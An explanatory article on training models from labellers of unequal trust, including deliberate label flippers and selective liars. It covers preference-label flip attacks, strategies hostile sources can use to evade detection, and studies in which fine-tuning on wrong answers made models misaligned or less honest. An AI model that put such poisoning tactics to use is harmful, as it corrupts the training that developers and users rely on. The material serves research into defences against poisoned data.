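# Learning from trusted and untrusted labellers when some labels are systematically flipped

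## The problem: labels from sources of unequal trust

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that come with answers, called labels, such as "malignant" for a lesion on a scan, "yes" for a question about a text, or "the second reply is better" for a pair of chatbot replies. The labels in a large dataset rarely come from one person. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet, a picture collection that drove much of the progress in computer vision, has about 14 million annotations from roughly 25,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These workers differ in skill and care, and a few may be dishonest. Learning from labellers of unequal trust means training a good model on such a mixture of labels, even when one source deliberately gives the opposite of the right answer.

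### Labellers and their accuracy

A labeller is anything that supplies answers for training. Ibrahim and colleagues include human workers, trained models and fixed decision rules. A document is also a labeller when a model trains on its claims. Researchers mostly call labellers annotators, workers, raters or experts.

A labeller's accuracy, p, is the probability that its answer is right. On yes/no questions, a coin toss has p = 0.5, and a labeller that always gives the opposite of the right answer has p = 0. A labeller that knows nothing also has p near 0.5. To be wrong nine times in ten, a labeller needs the right answers, or something that tracks them closely, and must report the opposite.

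Using a single p assumes that the labeller errs equally often on both answers, which is a simplification. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a model to the verdicts of five dentists who looked for decay on X-rays. Four of them were very good at recognising healthy teeth and much worse at spotting decay, while the fifth did better on decayed teeth than on healthy ones. A confusion matrix describes a labeller more fully. It is a table that gives, for each right answer, the probability of every answer the labeller might return, and it also covers questions with more than two possible answers. For such questions, a flipped label is a wrong answer that replaces the right one by a fixed rule, such as "dog" for every cat and "fox" for every dog, and a learner can correct the labels only by working out the rule.

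### Four kinds of labeller, three responses

Four kinds of labeller call for separate treatment:

- A reliable labeller is right far more often than chance, though it still makes mistakes.
- A careless labeller makes random errors. They have no consistent direction, and at worst the answers are no better than coin tosses.
- A consistent flipper gives the reverse of the right answer nearly every time.
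- A selective liar answers most questions honestly and lies about the rest, for instance about one topic.

A flipper or a selective liar is a deceptive labeller if it knows the right answer and deliberately gives a wrong one. A consistent flipper's motive doesn't change the learner's task, because a rater who reverses the scale by mistake produces the same labels as a saboteur.

A learner can trust a labeller, discount it (give its answers little or no weight) or invert it (read its answers as evidence for the opposite). In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) study simulated robots that learn from comparisons between two stretches of behaviour. In their approach, the learner trusts labellers who are imperfect but informative, gives little weight to those who are uninformative, and inverts those who are systematically opposed. They criticise existing methods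 for either weighting all feedback equally or filtering out the suspicious part. Filtering out a labeller who consistently flips answers discards information that the learner could recover by inverting them.

Trusting, inverting and discounting a labeller's answers all fail when the labeller lies selectively, because each method treats every answer the same way. If we trust the labeller, we accept the lies. If we invert the answers, we make the honest ones wrong, and if we discount them, we lose information from both. A selective liar can also have a high accuracy score, since a labeller who lies on a twentieth of the questions and never errs on the others has p = 0.95.

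### A, B and C

Suppose three labellers answer the same yes/no questions and make errors independently, so on any given question, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 10%, so C nearly always gives the opposite of the right answer.

If a developer pools all the labellers' answers, 60% of the labels are right. A majority vote raises this to 74.6%, which is still worse than using B alone. A and B are both right on 72% of the questions, so the majority is right on those however C votes. They disagree on another 26%, where C's vote decides the label and is right one time in ten, which adds 2.6 points.

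If the learner ignores C, the hostile labeller, its best policy is to side with A on the 26% of questions where A and B disagree, which gives 90% accuracy overall. If it inverts C's labels instead, they are right 90% of the time, as often as A's. Using them to settle the disagreements gets 23.4 of those 26 percentage points right and raises the accuracy of the majority vote to 95.4%.

The arithmetic takes the three accuracies as given. A learner that has only the labellers' answers must infer the accuracies without knowing which answers are correct.

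### Origins in medicine

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered this difficulty in patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response may be unavailable. Their model estimates each observer's error rates even then, using a repeated calculation they call "slow but sure". According to Pullin and colleagues, the data came from five anaesthetists who graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, working from a standard form. One of them graded the forms three times, several weeks apart. When Pullin and colleagues refitted the model, they found that all five were fairly accurate, their most common errors were off by one grade, and only five patients' grades remained in real doubt. The anaesthetists were competent but had some hard cases, and none of them systematically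 flipped grades.

Thirty years later, research had moved from estimating the truth to training a classifier. In *Supervised Learning from Multiple Experts*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2009) wanted software that would tell malignant regions from benign ones on medical images. A biopsy can determine the true label, but it is expensive and invasive, so developers often rely on the opinions of several radiologists. Taking a majority vote treats all of them as equally good, so several novices who make the same mistake can outvote one true expert. Raykar and colleagues instead modelled each radiologist as flipping the true label with a fixed probability, one for malignant cases and another for benign. Their method estimates these probabilities, the true labels and the classifier together.

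The first test used 2,115 mammogram regions with biopsy results and five simulated radiologists, two of them good and three slightly better than chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, a classifier trained on the majority vote scored 0.882, one trained with the new method scored 0.913, and one trained on the biopsy results scored 0.915. This test favoured the new method because the simulated radiologists erred in exactly the way it assumes. A fairer test used real opinions from four radiologists on 75 breast lesions. The majority vote scored 0.828, the new method 0.879 and the biopsy results 0.909, so the method closed somewhat more than half of the gap between training on the vote and training on biopsies.

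The paper's subtitle, about whom to trust "when everyone lies a bit", jokingly calls errors lies, and even the worst simulated radiologist was right more often than not. The longer journal version, *Learning From Crowds* (2010), acknowledges that some online annotators "may even be malicious". It also assumes that a labeller's error rates stay the same from case to case and that labellers err independently, while admitting that neither is quite true. Some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion, and almost all of them agree about an advanced cancer. These assumptions are tolerable approximations when labellers are honest, but a selective liar's error rates vary from case to case by design.

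### Fine-tuning, weights and prompts

The classifiers in those studies learned their whole task from the labels. A language model already has most of its abilities before it sees the labels, because it has been trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this later training into instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests, preference fine-tuning, which uses judgments about which answers are better, and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable results. A bad labeller can do harm wherever the training relies on someone's judgment instead of a check.

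A model might learn that C is unreliable from a prompt, the text it reads before it answers, or from fine-tuning, which changes its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. If a user writes in the prompt that C usually gives the reverse of the truth, a capable model may take account of that while it can read the prompt, but its weights stay the same. Changes from fine-tuning carry over to every later conversation. When a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of C's answers, each training step moves the weights toward reproducing the label, whoever supplied it, unless the developer builds the labeller's identity into the procedure or the model learns the difference between labellers from the examples. Source-blind training treats all labels alike, regardless of who gave them.

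### Preference labels and the Bradley–Terry formula

For many requests nobody can write down the one right answer, so developers ask for a comparison. This is practical because, according to Lambert, both people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one. A preference label records that one answer to a prompt is better than another. The label is only relative, so if both answers are wrong, it marks the less wrong one as better.

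To turn comparisons into something a model can learn from, developers usually suppose that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the higher score wins more often as the gap grows. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of about 2.2 gives 0.9, and a deficit of the same size gives 0.1. Only the gap counts, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A reward model is a model that learns such scores from preference labels. For each label, training works to reduce the loss

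loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

which is close to zero when the chosen answer already leads by a wide margin.

A flipped preference label swaps the chosen answer with the rejected one. Suppose the reward model correctly scores the better answer 2.2 above the worse one. A correct label then has a loss of about 0.1 and a flipped one a loss of about 2.3. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label pushes on the gap between the scores. Its size is about 0.1 for the correct label and 0.9 for the flipped one, which pushes in the opposite direction, so one flipped label can offset nine correct ones on such a pair. Hosseini and colleagues add trust to the loss by multiplying the gap by a number for each labeller. A positive number amounts to trusting the labeller, a number near zero to discounting them, and a negative number to inverting their labels.

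The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all labellers share one set of scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the ways people violate this assumption, including differences of taste, and cites a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot identify the mixture of tastes behind them. Identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers. Differences of taste make deception harder to define for preferences than for facts, because a labeller who keeps disagreeing with the others may be flipping labels or may honestly prefer different answers. On yes/no questions with a right answer, such as those that A, B and C face, differences of taste cannot explain the disagreement.

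### Judgments that nobody can check in full

Developers buy labels because they cannot judge everything themselves, and for the same reason they can check only a limited number of the labels they buy. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. AI models now do a good part of the labelling. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model chooses which of two answers better fits a written principle, and its choices serve as the preference labels.

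Human and AI labellers tend to make different kinds of errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is "low-noise and high-bias". Much of the human error is therefore careless and averages out over enough labels. An AI labeller with a wrong idea applies it throughout the dataset, so more labels from the same model don't correct it. Humans also have shared biases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. On questions where the confident answer is the false one, this reverses the labels, even though no one means to deceive.

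Some labellers may have a motive to give false labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points to work showing that annotators who want to steer the model can gain by misreporting their preferences, and it treats anyone who understands how the developer combines the answers as a strategic participant. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that flip only a small, chosen subset of preference pairs to push the model toward a behaviour the attacker wants. It finds that defences for training on a fixed set of preferences have mostly dealt with random errors and shifts in the data rather than deliberate flips.

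## What flipped labels do to a fine-tuned language model

Suppose a developer uses source-blind training on the pooled answers of A, B and C. The usual loss for a yes/no question is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. If a fraction q of the labels on some kind of question are right, and the model gives the right answer a probability s, the average loss is

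loss = −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s)

which is lowest at s = q. The model therefore learns to reproduce the proportions in the pool. When it has to pick one answer, it picks the one that more than half of the labels support.

### Where the pool turns false

When A, B and C each supply a third of the labels, q is 0.6. A model with enough data gives the right answer a probability of 60% and picks it every time, so it is more accurate than A, the best of its labellers. The majority vote did worse because it had only three labels for each question. A model that learns a general rule draws on thousands of labels for similar questions, so the errors average out.

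If C supplies half of the labels and A and B a quarter each, then q = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.475, and the same model settles on the reversed answer. If A and B split the rest equally, the answer reverses once C supplies more than about 46.7% of the labels.

When C supplies half the pool, more data makes the majority label less likely to be right. The majority of 101 labels drawn at random from that pool is right about 31% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 only about 6%. For the equal pool, the majority of 101 labels is right about 98% of the time.

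Random errors dilute the signal, so the model needs more data to find it, but unlike systematic flips they don't favour the wrong answer. If a labeller who tosses a coin replaced C and also supplied half of the labels, 67.5% of the pool would be right. If the coin-tosser supplied 90%, 53.5% would still be right. The contrast grows with more than two possible answers, because random errors spread across the wrong answers while a fixed flipping rule concentrates its errors on one.

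Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same boundary for reinforcement learning in which a checker, such as a set of software tests, accepts or rejects each answer the model writes. They define J as the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If b is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, training changes it at the rate

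db/dt = −η (J/σ) b² (1 − b)²

where η is the step size and σ measures the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model gives some answers of each kind, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. A checker that judges right and wrong answers equally well, with accuracy q, has J = 2q − 1. That is 0.2 for the equal pool and −0.05 for the pool that C dominates. Above zero, noise affects only the speed: b eventually shrinks like 1/t² with a perfect checker and like 1/t with one that sometimes rejects right answers. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward, accuracy on new tasks rose for J above zero and fell for J below it.

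Real training runs stop long before that limit. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no harmless level of wrong labels, with measurable losses at 20–30%. At 50%, every improved algorithm tested finished 3.1–7.3% below the standard one trained on clean data. Slower learning within a fixed budget could explain much of this, so the two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Slower learning less easily explains why the models' reasoning was also shorter, averaging 932 tokens (word pieces) when every label was wrong, compared with 1,343 on clean data.

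### Flipped labels in fine-tuning experiments

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three models that are small and old by current standards. One task was to say whether a review was positive or negative. The experimenters flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the 10,000 training labels and measured accuracy on clean test reviews:

| Model | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
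| GPT-2 (0.12 billion weights) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

According to the calculation above, a learner with enough data can still learn the correct answers when 40% of labels are flipped. These models only partly managed this, and one reason is which labels the experimenters flipped. GPT-2 fell to 75.5% when they flipped the examples with the most influence on the model, but only to 82.3% when they flipped examples at random. The 50% threshold applies to each kind of question separately, so a labeller who flips 40% of all labels can flip a clear majority of those on one topic.

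Accuracy also depends on chance, so a single run at 40% noise is a poor guide to the next one. Repeating the Llama-2 run at that level with three other random seeds, which change the starting values and the order of the examples, gave accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The last figure is well below guessing, but that does not necessarily mean the model had learned to reverse its answers, because it writes its label as free text and anything other than the expected word counts as wrong.

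On the other two tasks, the wrong labels followed no fixed rule. The experimenters used a random answer to another question, or an unrelated French sentence as the translation. With 40% of the labels wrong, Qwen2's question-answering score fell from 68.0 to 49.7, while Llama-2's translation score fell only slightly, from 52.0 to 50.4. Typing errors in the questions did little harm on any task.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on short factual statements for *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for tracing a model's output back to its training examples. They chose a set of answers and, in half of the examples containing each one, replaced it with the same wrong answer each time, such as "Canada" for "Italy". This put the pool exactly at the tipping point, as if an honest source and a flipper had contributed equally.

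On facts absent from the training data, Llama-3.1-8B then gave the planted wrong answer 43.6% of the time and the right one 37.2%. Without those training examples, it was right 85.5% of the time. Llama-3.2-1B, with about an eighth as many weights, gave planted answers 13.6% of the time, and its share of right answers rose from 51.2% to 57.0%. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the larger model probably had many of the facts already from its earlier training, so the honest half of the data could improve its answers only a little, while the corrupted half could make them much worse. Because the test used new facts, the model must have learned the swap as a rule. For instance, one training example said that an Italian cheese came from Canada, and a model trained on such examples then said that Pietro Ferrero, an Italian, died in Canada.

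The largest model lost the least accuracy on flipped reviews in one study but the most on planted facts in the other, so a developer can't count on a bigger model being less affected by a labeller who flips labels.

### First the pattern, then the errors

A model that trains for long enough can also memorise individual wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tracked this in small networks. After five passes through data in which 40% of the labels were wrong, the network still gave the true answer on 95.7% of the mislabelled examples. Accuracy on new data peaked between the third and sixth passes, and memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth pass. After 200 passes, the network reproduced at least 96% of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new data had declined.

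The usual explanation is that correct labels share a pattern, so their gradients add up, while the gradients from scattered errors point in many directions and largely cancel. Once the model fits the pattern, each wrong label produces a much larger gradient than a correct one, as with flipped preference labels. Further training then mostly fits the exceptions to the pattern.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, looked inside models as this happened. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add four-digit numbers, and gave 5% of the 40,000 training sums a wrong answer. By step 4,000 the model answered nearly all of the mislabelled sums correctly, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong labels. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all of those labels and still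 solved nearly all new sums correctly.

Before the last layer, the correct first digit could be read from the model's internal state on about half of the mislabelled sums, and the memorised wrong digit on about a tenth. At the last layer, the correct digit could be read on almost none of them and the wrong digit on almost all. The model still computed the right answer, but replaced it with the memorised one at the end. Du and colleagues tested error rates of only 2%, 5% and 10%, and expect generalisation to collapse as the rate rises.

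Models don't always fit correct labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that models doing arithmetic fitted the wrong labels faster when each training step used the whole dataset. It attributes this to each wrong label having a stronger effect on the training update. The gap was wider when wrong labels were rarer.

Where a model learns general patterns before it memorises exceptions, as is usual, a developer can stop training before memorisation sets in. This helps against careless labellers, whose errors have no pattern, but much less against C, whose flips are as regular as correct labels. If C supplies half of the labels, the model learns the reversed pattern first and memorises the honest labels from A and B later, as exceptions. Stopping early would then leave the model with the reversed pattern, before it has learned the honest labels.

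Partly regular errors fall between these two cases. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a finding that BERT, an older language model, tolerates artificial random errors but does much worse with realistic ones, which depend on the content of the example. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites a similar finding for training on worked solutions, that models tolerate many isolated calculation errors but are significantly harmed by a few logical errors that corrupt every later step.

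### Whether the harm stays in the task

The damage described so far has been wrong answers to the questions the bad labels were about. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, then an OpenAI flagship model, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws. They called this emergent misalignment.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended the result to ordinary wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with incorrect replies in a single field, such as health, law, car maintenance or mathematics, and then tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Incorrect replies produced this kind of misalignment in every field,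 but correct replies did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more of it than obvious ones.

Wang and colleagues tested how much wrong data this takes by mixing correct and incorrect replies in training sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for subtly wrong health advice, but only at 75% for insecure code. They attribute this misalignment to characters the model learned from its earlier training text, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers, they argue, strengthens whichever character would give such answers. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned replies, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such replies. Activity along this direction rose noticeably with only 5% incorrect data, when the behavioural tests still showed no misalignment.

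Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, give the fullest results by share of wrong data, also for GPT-4o with 6,000 examples. In the table, "harmful elsewhere" is the share of answers to questions outside finance that an AI judge placed in the two worst grades of a five-point scale:

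| Wrong examples in training | Poor or dangerous code | Dangerous finance advice (obvious errors) | Harmful elsewhere (obvious finance errors) | Harmful elsewhere (subtle finance errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 51% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 49% | 72% | 22.5% | 38.9% |

Most of the damage occurs once wrong examples outnumber right ones, as the threshold calculation would suggest. These figures don't show the dramatic drop at 10% wrong examples that Ouyang and colleagues warn of in their conclusion, since 4% of GPT-4o's code was already poor or dangerous without any fine-tuning. The share of finance answers rated excellent did fall sharply at 10%, from 89% to 16%, but they trained no model on wholly correct data, so fine-tuning itself may have caused that drop.

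Honesty may be easier to damage than these numbers suggest. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, for instance when told to sell a product they have just described as unsafe. On one such test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.3 for honesty after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. Training on ordinary data with 1% wrong medical answers mixed in cut Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score by 25% and Llama's by 8%, relative to the original models.

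The smaller effects deserve caution, because they don't rise steadily with the share of wrong answers in the training data. On a second benchmark, Llama's rate of deception was 25.7% with no wrong answers, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed with up to 20% wrong answers, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss any loss of honesty.

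### A bad character or a wrong mapping

A more modest reading is that a model trained on flipped labels may learn only a mapping from a certain kind of question to a certain wrong answer, and remain as honest elsewhere as it was before. Similarly, someone who learns a wrong date from a misprinted textbook is mistaken about the date but hasn't become less honest.

Several results fit this reading. Du and colleagues' transformers kept their ability to add while reproducing false sums. In experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, a model that wrote poor or dangerous code half the time gave no harmful answers elsewhere. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early prevented misalignment in most cases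 while keeping over 90% of task performance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training data, such as reply length. Some apparent changes in a model's character could therefore be responses to the style of its training data.

The control groups are evidence against the mapping reading. Wang and colleagues trained models on correct replies in the same fields and saw no misalignment, so fine-tuning on the topic alone can't be the cause, though right and wrong replies may still differ in style. Their steering experiments are stronger evidence against it, because a mapping confined to car advice wouldn't explain why one internal direction raises and lowers misbehaviour on unrelated questions.

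Both readings may be right, for different data. On the persona account, training on wrong answers affects a model's wider behaviour when some familiar character would give those answers. A villain or a satirist might give reckless medical advice, but no particular character would swap Italy for Canada. Wrong mathematics fits this account less well, since it also produced misalignment in GPT-4o. There is little evidence about labellers like C, who supply only a yes or a no, because the fine-tuning experiments on misalignment used full written replies or code. However, Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers, and it became misaligned even though each reward was a single number.

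A repair experiment in the same study suggests that a model can lose most of the misaligned character it learned alongside a wrong mapping and still keep some of the mapping. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it further on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code, or a similar number of good health answers, reduced misalignment on unrelated questions to 0.5% or less. But the model given health answers remained more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code.

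## How much a flipped label is worth when the labeller is known

Source-blind training goes wrong on a pool that C dominates because it ignores which labels come from C, the one fact that would make them useful. Suppose instead that the learner knows who gave each label and how accurate each labeller is. If the labellers err independently, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right before the learner sees any labels, Bayes' rule determines how much each label should count.

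### The best weight for each labeller

Take a labeller with accuracy p who answers "yes". The labeller gives this answer with probability p if yes is right, and with probability 1 − p if no is right. By Bayes' rule, the label multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), and a "no" from the same labeller divides them by that amount. Because the errors are independent, the factors from several labellers multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

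ln(odds of yes) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here x is +1 for a "yes" and −1 for a "no", and the learner answers yes when the sum is positive. The weights are 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B and −2.20 for C. Liars need no special rule, because an accuracy below 0.5 gives a negative weight, which inverts the labeller's answers. If the accuracy is exactly 0.5, the weight is zero and the learner ignores the answers.

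Nitzan and Paroush (1982) derived these weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* for groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's three departments. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) reports that Shapley proved the same theorem in 1979 and then learned that it was already known in pattern recognition and automata theory. Its example is a committee of two experts who are each right 90% of the time and three other members who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one expert alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because it follows the experts when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

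A labeller's weight depends only on that labeller's accuracy, so adding people to the group never changes the weights of those already in it.

### One question, three treatments of C

Suppose A answers yes to a question, while B and C answer no. The majority answer is no. If the learner ignores C, the log-odds of yes are 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, which gives odds of 2.25 to 1 and a probability of 0.69. If the learner inverts C's answer, it adds another 2.20 in favour of yes, raising the odds to 20.25 to 1 and the probability to 0.95.

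Discounting and inverting give the same answer here, but with different certainty. If C also says yes, discounting C still gives yes with probability 0.69, but inverting C gives no with probability 0.80, because C's yes is then evidence against A's.

The learner doesn't need to know C's accuracy exactly. Any estimate between about 3% and 30% produces the same decisions, because C's inverted label then settles every disagreement between A and B but can't outvote them when they agree. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, found more generally that as the estimates move away from the true values, the accuracy of the vote stays flat for a while and then drops in steps. The learner's stated confidence, however, shifts with every change in the estimate.

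### Information per label

Information theory measures the worth of a label in bits. One bit is enough to settle a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A label from a labeller with accuracy p carries

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty that remains after the learner reads the label. It is the same for p and 1 − p, so a consistent liar's labels are worth as much as those of an equally consistent truth-teller. Labels from someone who guesses are worth nothing. A and C each supply 0.53 bits per label and B supplies 0.28, so C's labels are worth nearly twice as much as B's, even though B is honest.

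C's labels have this value only if the learner knows which labels are C's. When A, B and C contribute equally to the pool, a label carries 0.45 bits on average with the labeller's name attached and 0.03 bits without it, a loss of more than nine-tenths. If C supplies half of the pool, the average rises slightly to 0.47 bits with names but falls to about 0.002 bits without them.

The same symmetry appears in a bound on the error rate of larger groups. *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2015) proves that the weighted vote errs with probability at most e^(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (p − ½) ln(p/(1 − p)) over all labellers. Both factors are negative when p is below 0.5, so their product is positive and a flipper lowers the bound as much as an equally consistent honest labeller. With ten labellers like A, ten like B and ten like C, the bound is below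 one in 50,000, compared with about one in 650 without the ten flippers. The bound is loose for small groups. For A, B and C alone it is 34%, while their actual error rate is 4.6%.

When one answer is much more common than the other, a labeller can be highly accurate without telling the learner anything. If 95% of the right answers are "no", a labeller who always says no is right 95% of the time. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) avoids this problem by rating each labeller separately on the two answers, as the radiology study did. Here α is the probability that the labeller is right when the true answer is yes, and β is the probability when it is no. Each labeller's score is (α + β − 1)², which is zero for anyone whose answers don't depend on the truth and one for both a perfect labeller and one who always flips the answer.

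With separate rates, a "yes" has a weight of ln(α/(1 − β)) and a "no" has a different one. This suits labellers like the dentists who recognised healthy teeth better than decayed ones. The learner also has to add the prior log-odds of yes. If only 5% of right answers are yes, this term is −2.94 and lowers the probability of yes in the example from 0.95 to 0.52.

### The cost of inverting an honest labeller

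*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) studies networks in which a central node pools yes/no reports from sensors, some of them hostile. If the node knows which sensors always flip their reports, it can cancel the attack by flipping those reports back. The usual advice is still to discount such sources instead. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend identifying and excluding both annotators who answer at random and those who answer wrongly on purpose.

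The disagreement turns on how sure the learner can be. The table gives the share of questions that the learner gets right with A, B and C, depending on how it treats C and what C actually does:

| Treatment of C | C flips (10% right) | C guesses (50%) | C is honest (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 74.6% | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Discount | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Invert | 95.4% | 85.0% | 74.6% |

Inverting C's labels gains 5.4 points over discounting them if C is a flipper and loses 15.4 if C is honest. If C must be one or the other, inverting is best only when the learner is more than 74% sure that C is a flipper. Trusting C is best when that probability is below 26%, and discounting is best in between.

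If C is honest, inverting C's labels also makes the learner confidently wrong. When A says yes and B and C say no, the learner puts the probability of yes at 0.95, but the correct probability is 0.20.

A and B are known to be reliable here. Abrardo and colleagues also consider the case in which every source is equally likely to be honest or a flipper, and conclude that the centre can then do no better than guess at random.

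Honest labellers are also easy to misjudge on matters of opinion. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods for removing spammers (annotators who give careless or worthless answers) from subjective labelling tasks. Most spammers' labels were distributed much like those of good annotators, and spammers were often less random than the rest. Under most methods, removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinions without catching spammers more accurately. Inverting a sincere dissenter's labels is worse than discounting them, because it also adds a vote for the view that person rejects.

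### Weights for uncertain accuracies

A learner can build its uncertainty into the weight. Suppose it has checked m of a labeller's answers and found k of them right. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the best weight according to Berend and Kontorovich is

w = ln((1 + k) / (1 + m − k))

With no checks, C's weight is zero, so the learner ignores C's labels. One wrong answer moves the weight to −0.69. After nine wrong answers out of ten it is −1.61, still much less negative than the −2.20 C would get if the learner were certain that C's accuracy was 10%. Using the observed frequency in the original formula is much riskier, because if the only checked answer were wrong, C's weight would be negative infinity.

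Berend and Kontorovich compared these methods on simulated groups of five whose accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The cautious weights did best however many answers were checked. The original formula needed about 60 checked answers per labeller before it beat even a crude weight, the observed frequency minus one half. A simple majority was right half the time, since flippers were as common as honest labellers.

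Caution also makes sense because overestimating a labeller's reliability usually does more harm than underestimating it, as Bai and colleagues found. The likely reason is that a labeller with a large weight decides more of the votes. Their analysis covers only labellers with reliability above 0.5, but a flipper is mathematically such a labeller once the learner has inverted its answers. Overestimating its reliability then means believing that it flips labels more consistently than it does.

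### A labeller who reacts

Bai and colleagues leave out labellers below 0.5 because a hostile source that knows the learner is inverting its answers can start telling the truth. In the table, C would then cut the learner's accuracy from 95.4% to 74.6%. Discounting C keeps accuracy at 90% whatever C does, so it is the better policy when a labeller can find out how the learner treats its answers.

C could also start guessing. Abrardo and colleagues found that hostile sensors can do more damage by reporting at random than by always flipping, especially when the centre has enough observations to identify them. *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks* (2017) reports a simulation in which 45% of the sensors were hostile. Always flipping was the better attack when the centre judged up to 13 observations together, and random reporting was better beyond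 that. Guessing gives up the chance to mislead a naive centre, but it also prevents a well-informed centre from recovering the truth by inverting the reports.

### Wrong answers without a rule

When there are more than two possible answers, correcting a labeller's flipped labels means undoing a fixed rule. *GPM* (2020), a statistical model of how annotators behave, includes simulated annotators who reverse a rating scale. If the true rating on a scale from 1 to N is y, they report N − y + 1, so on a five-point scale "excellent" becomes "very bad" and the middle rating stays the same. A learner given this rule can recover every true rating exactly.

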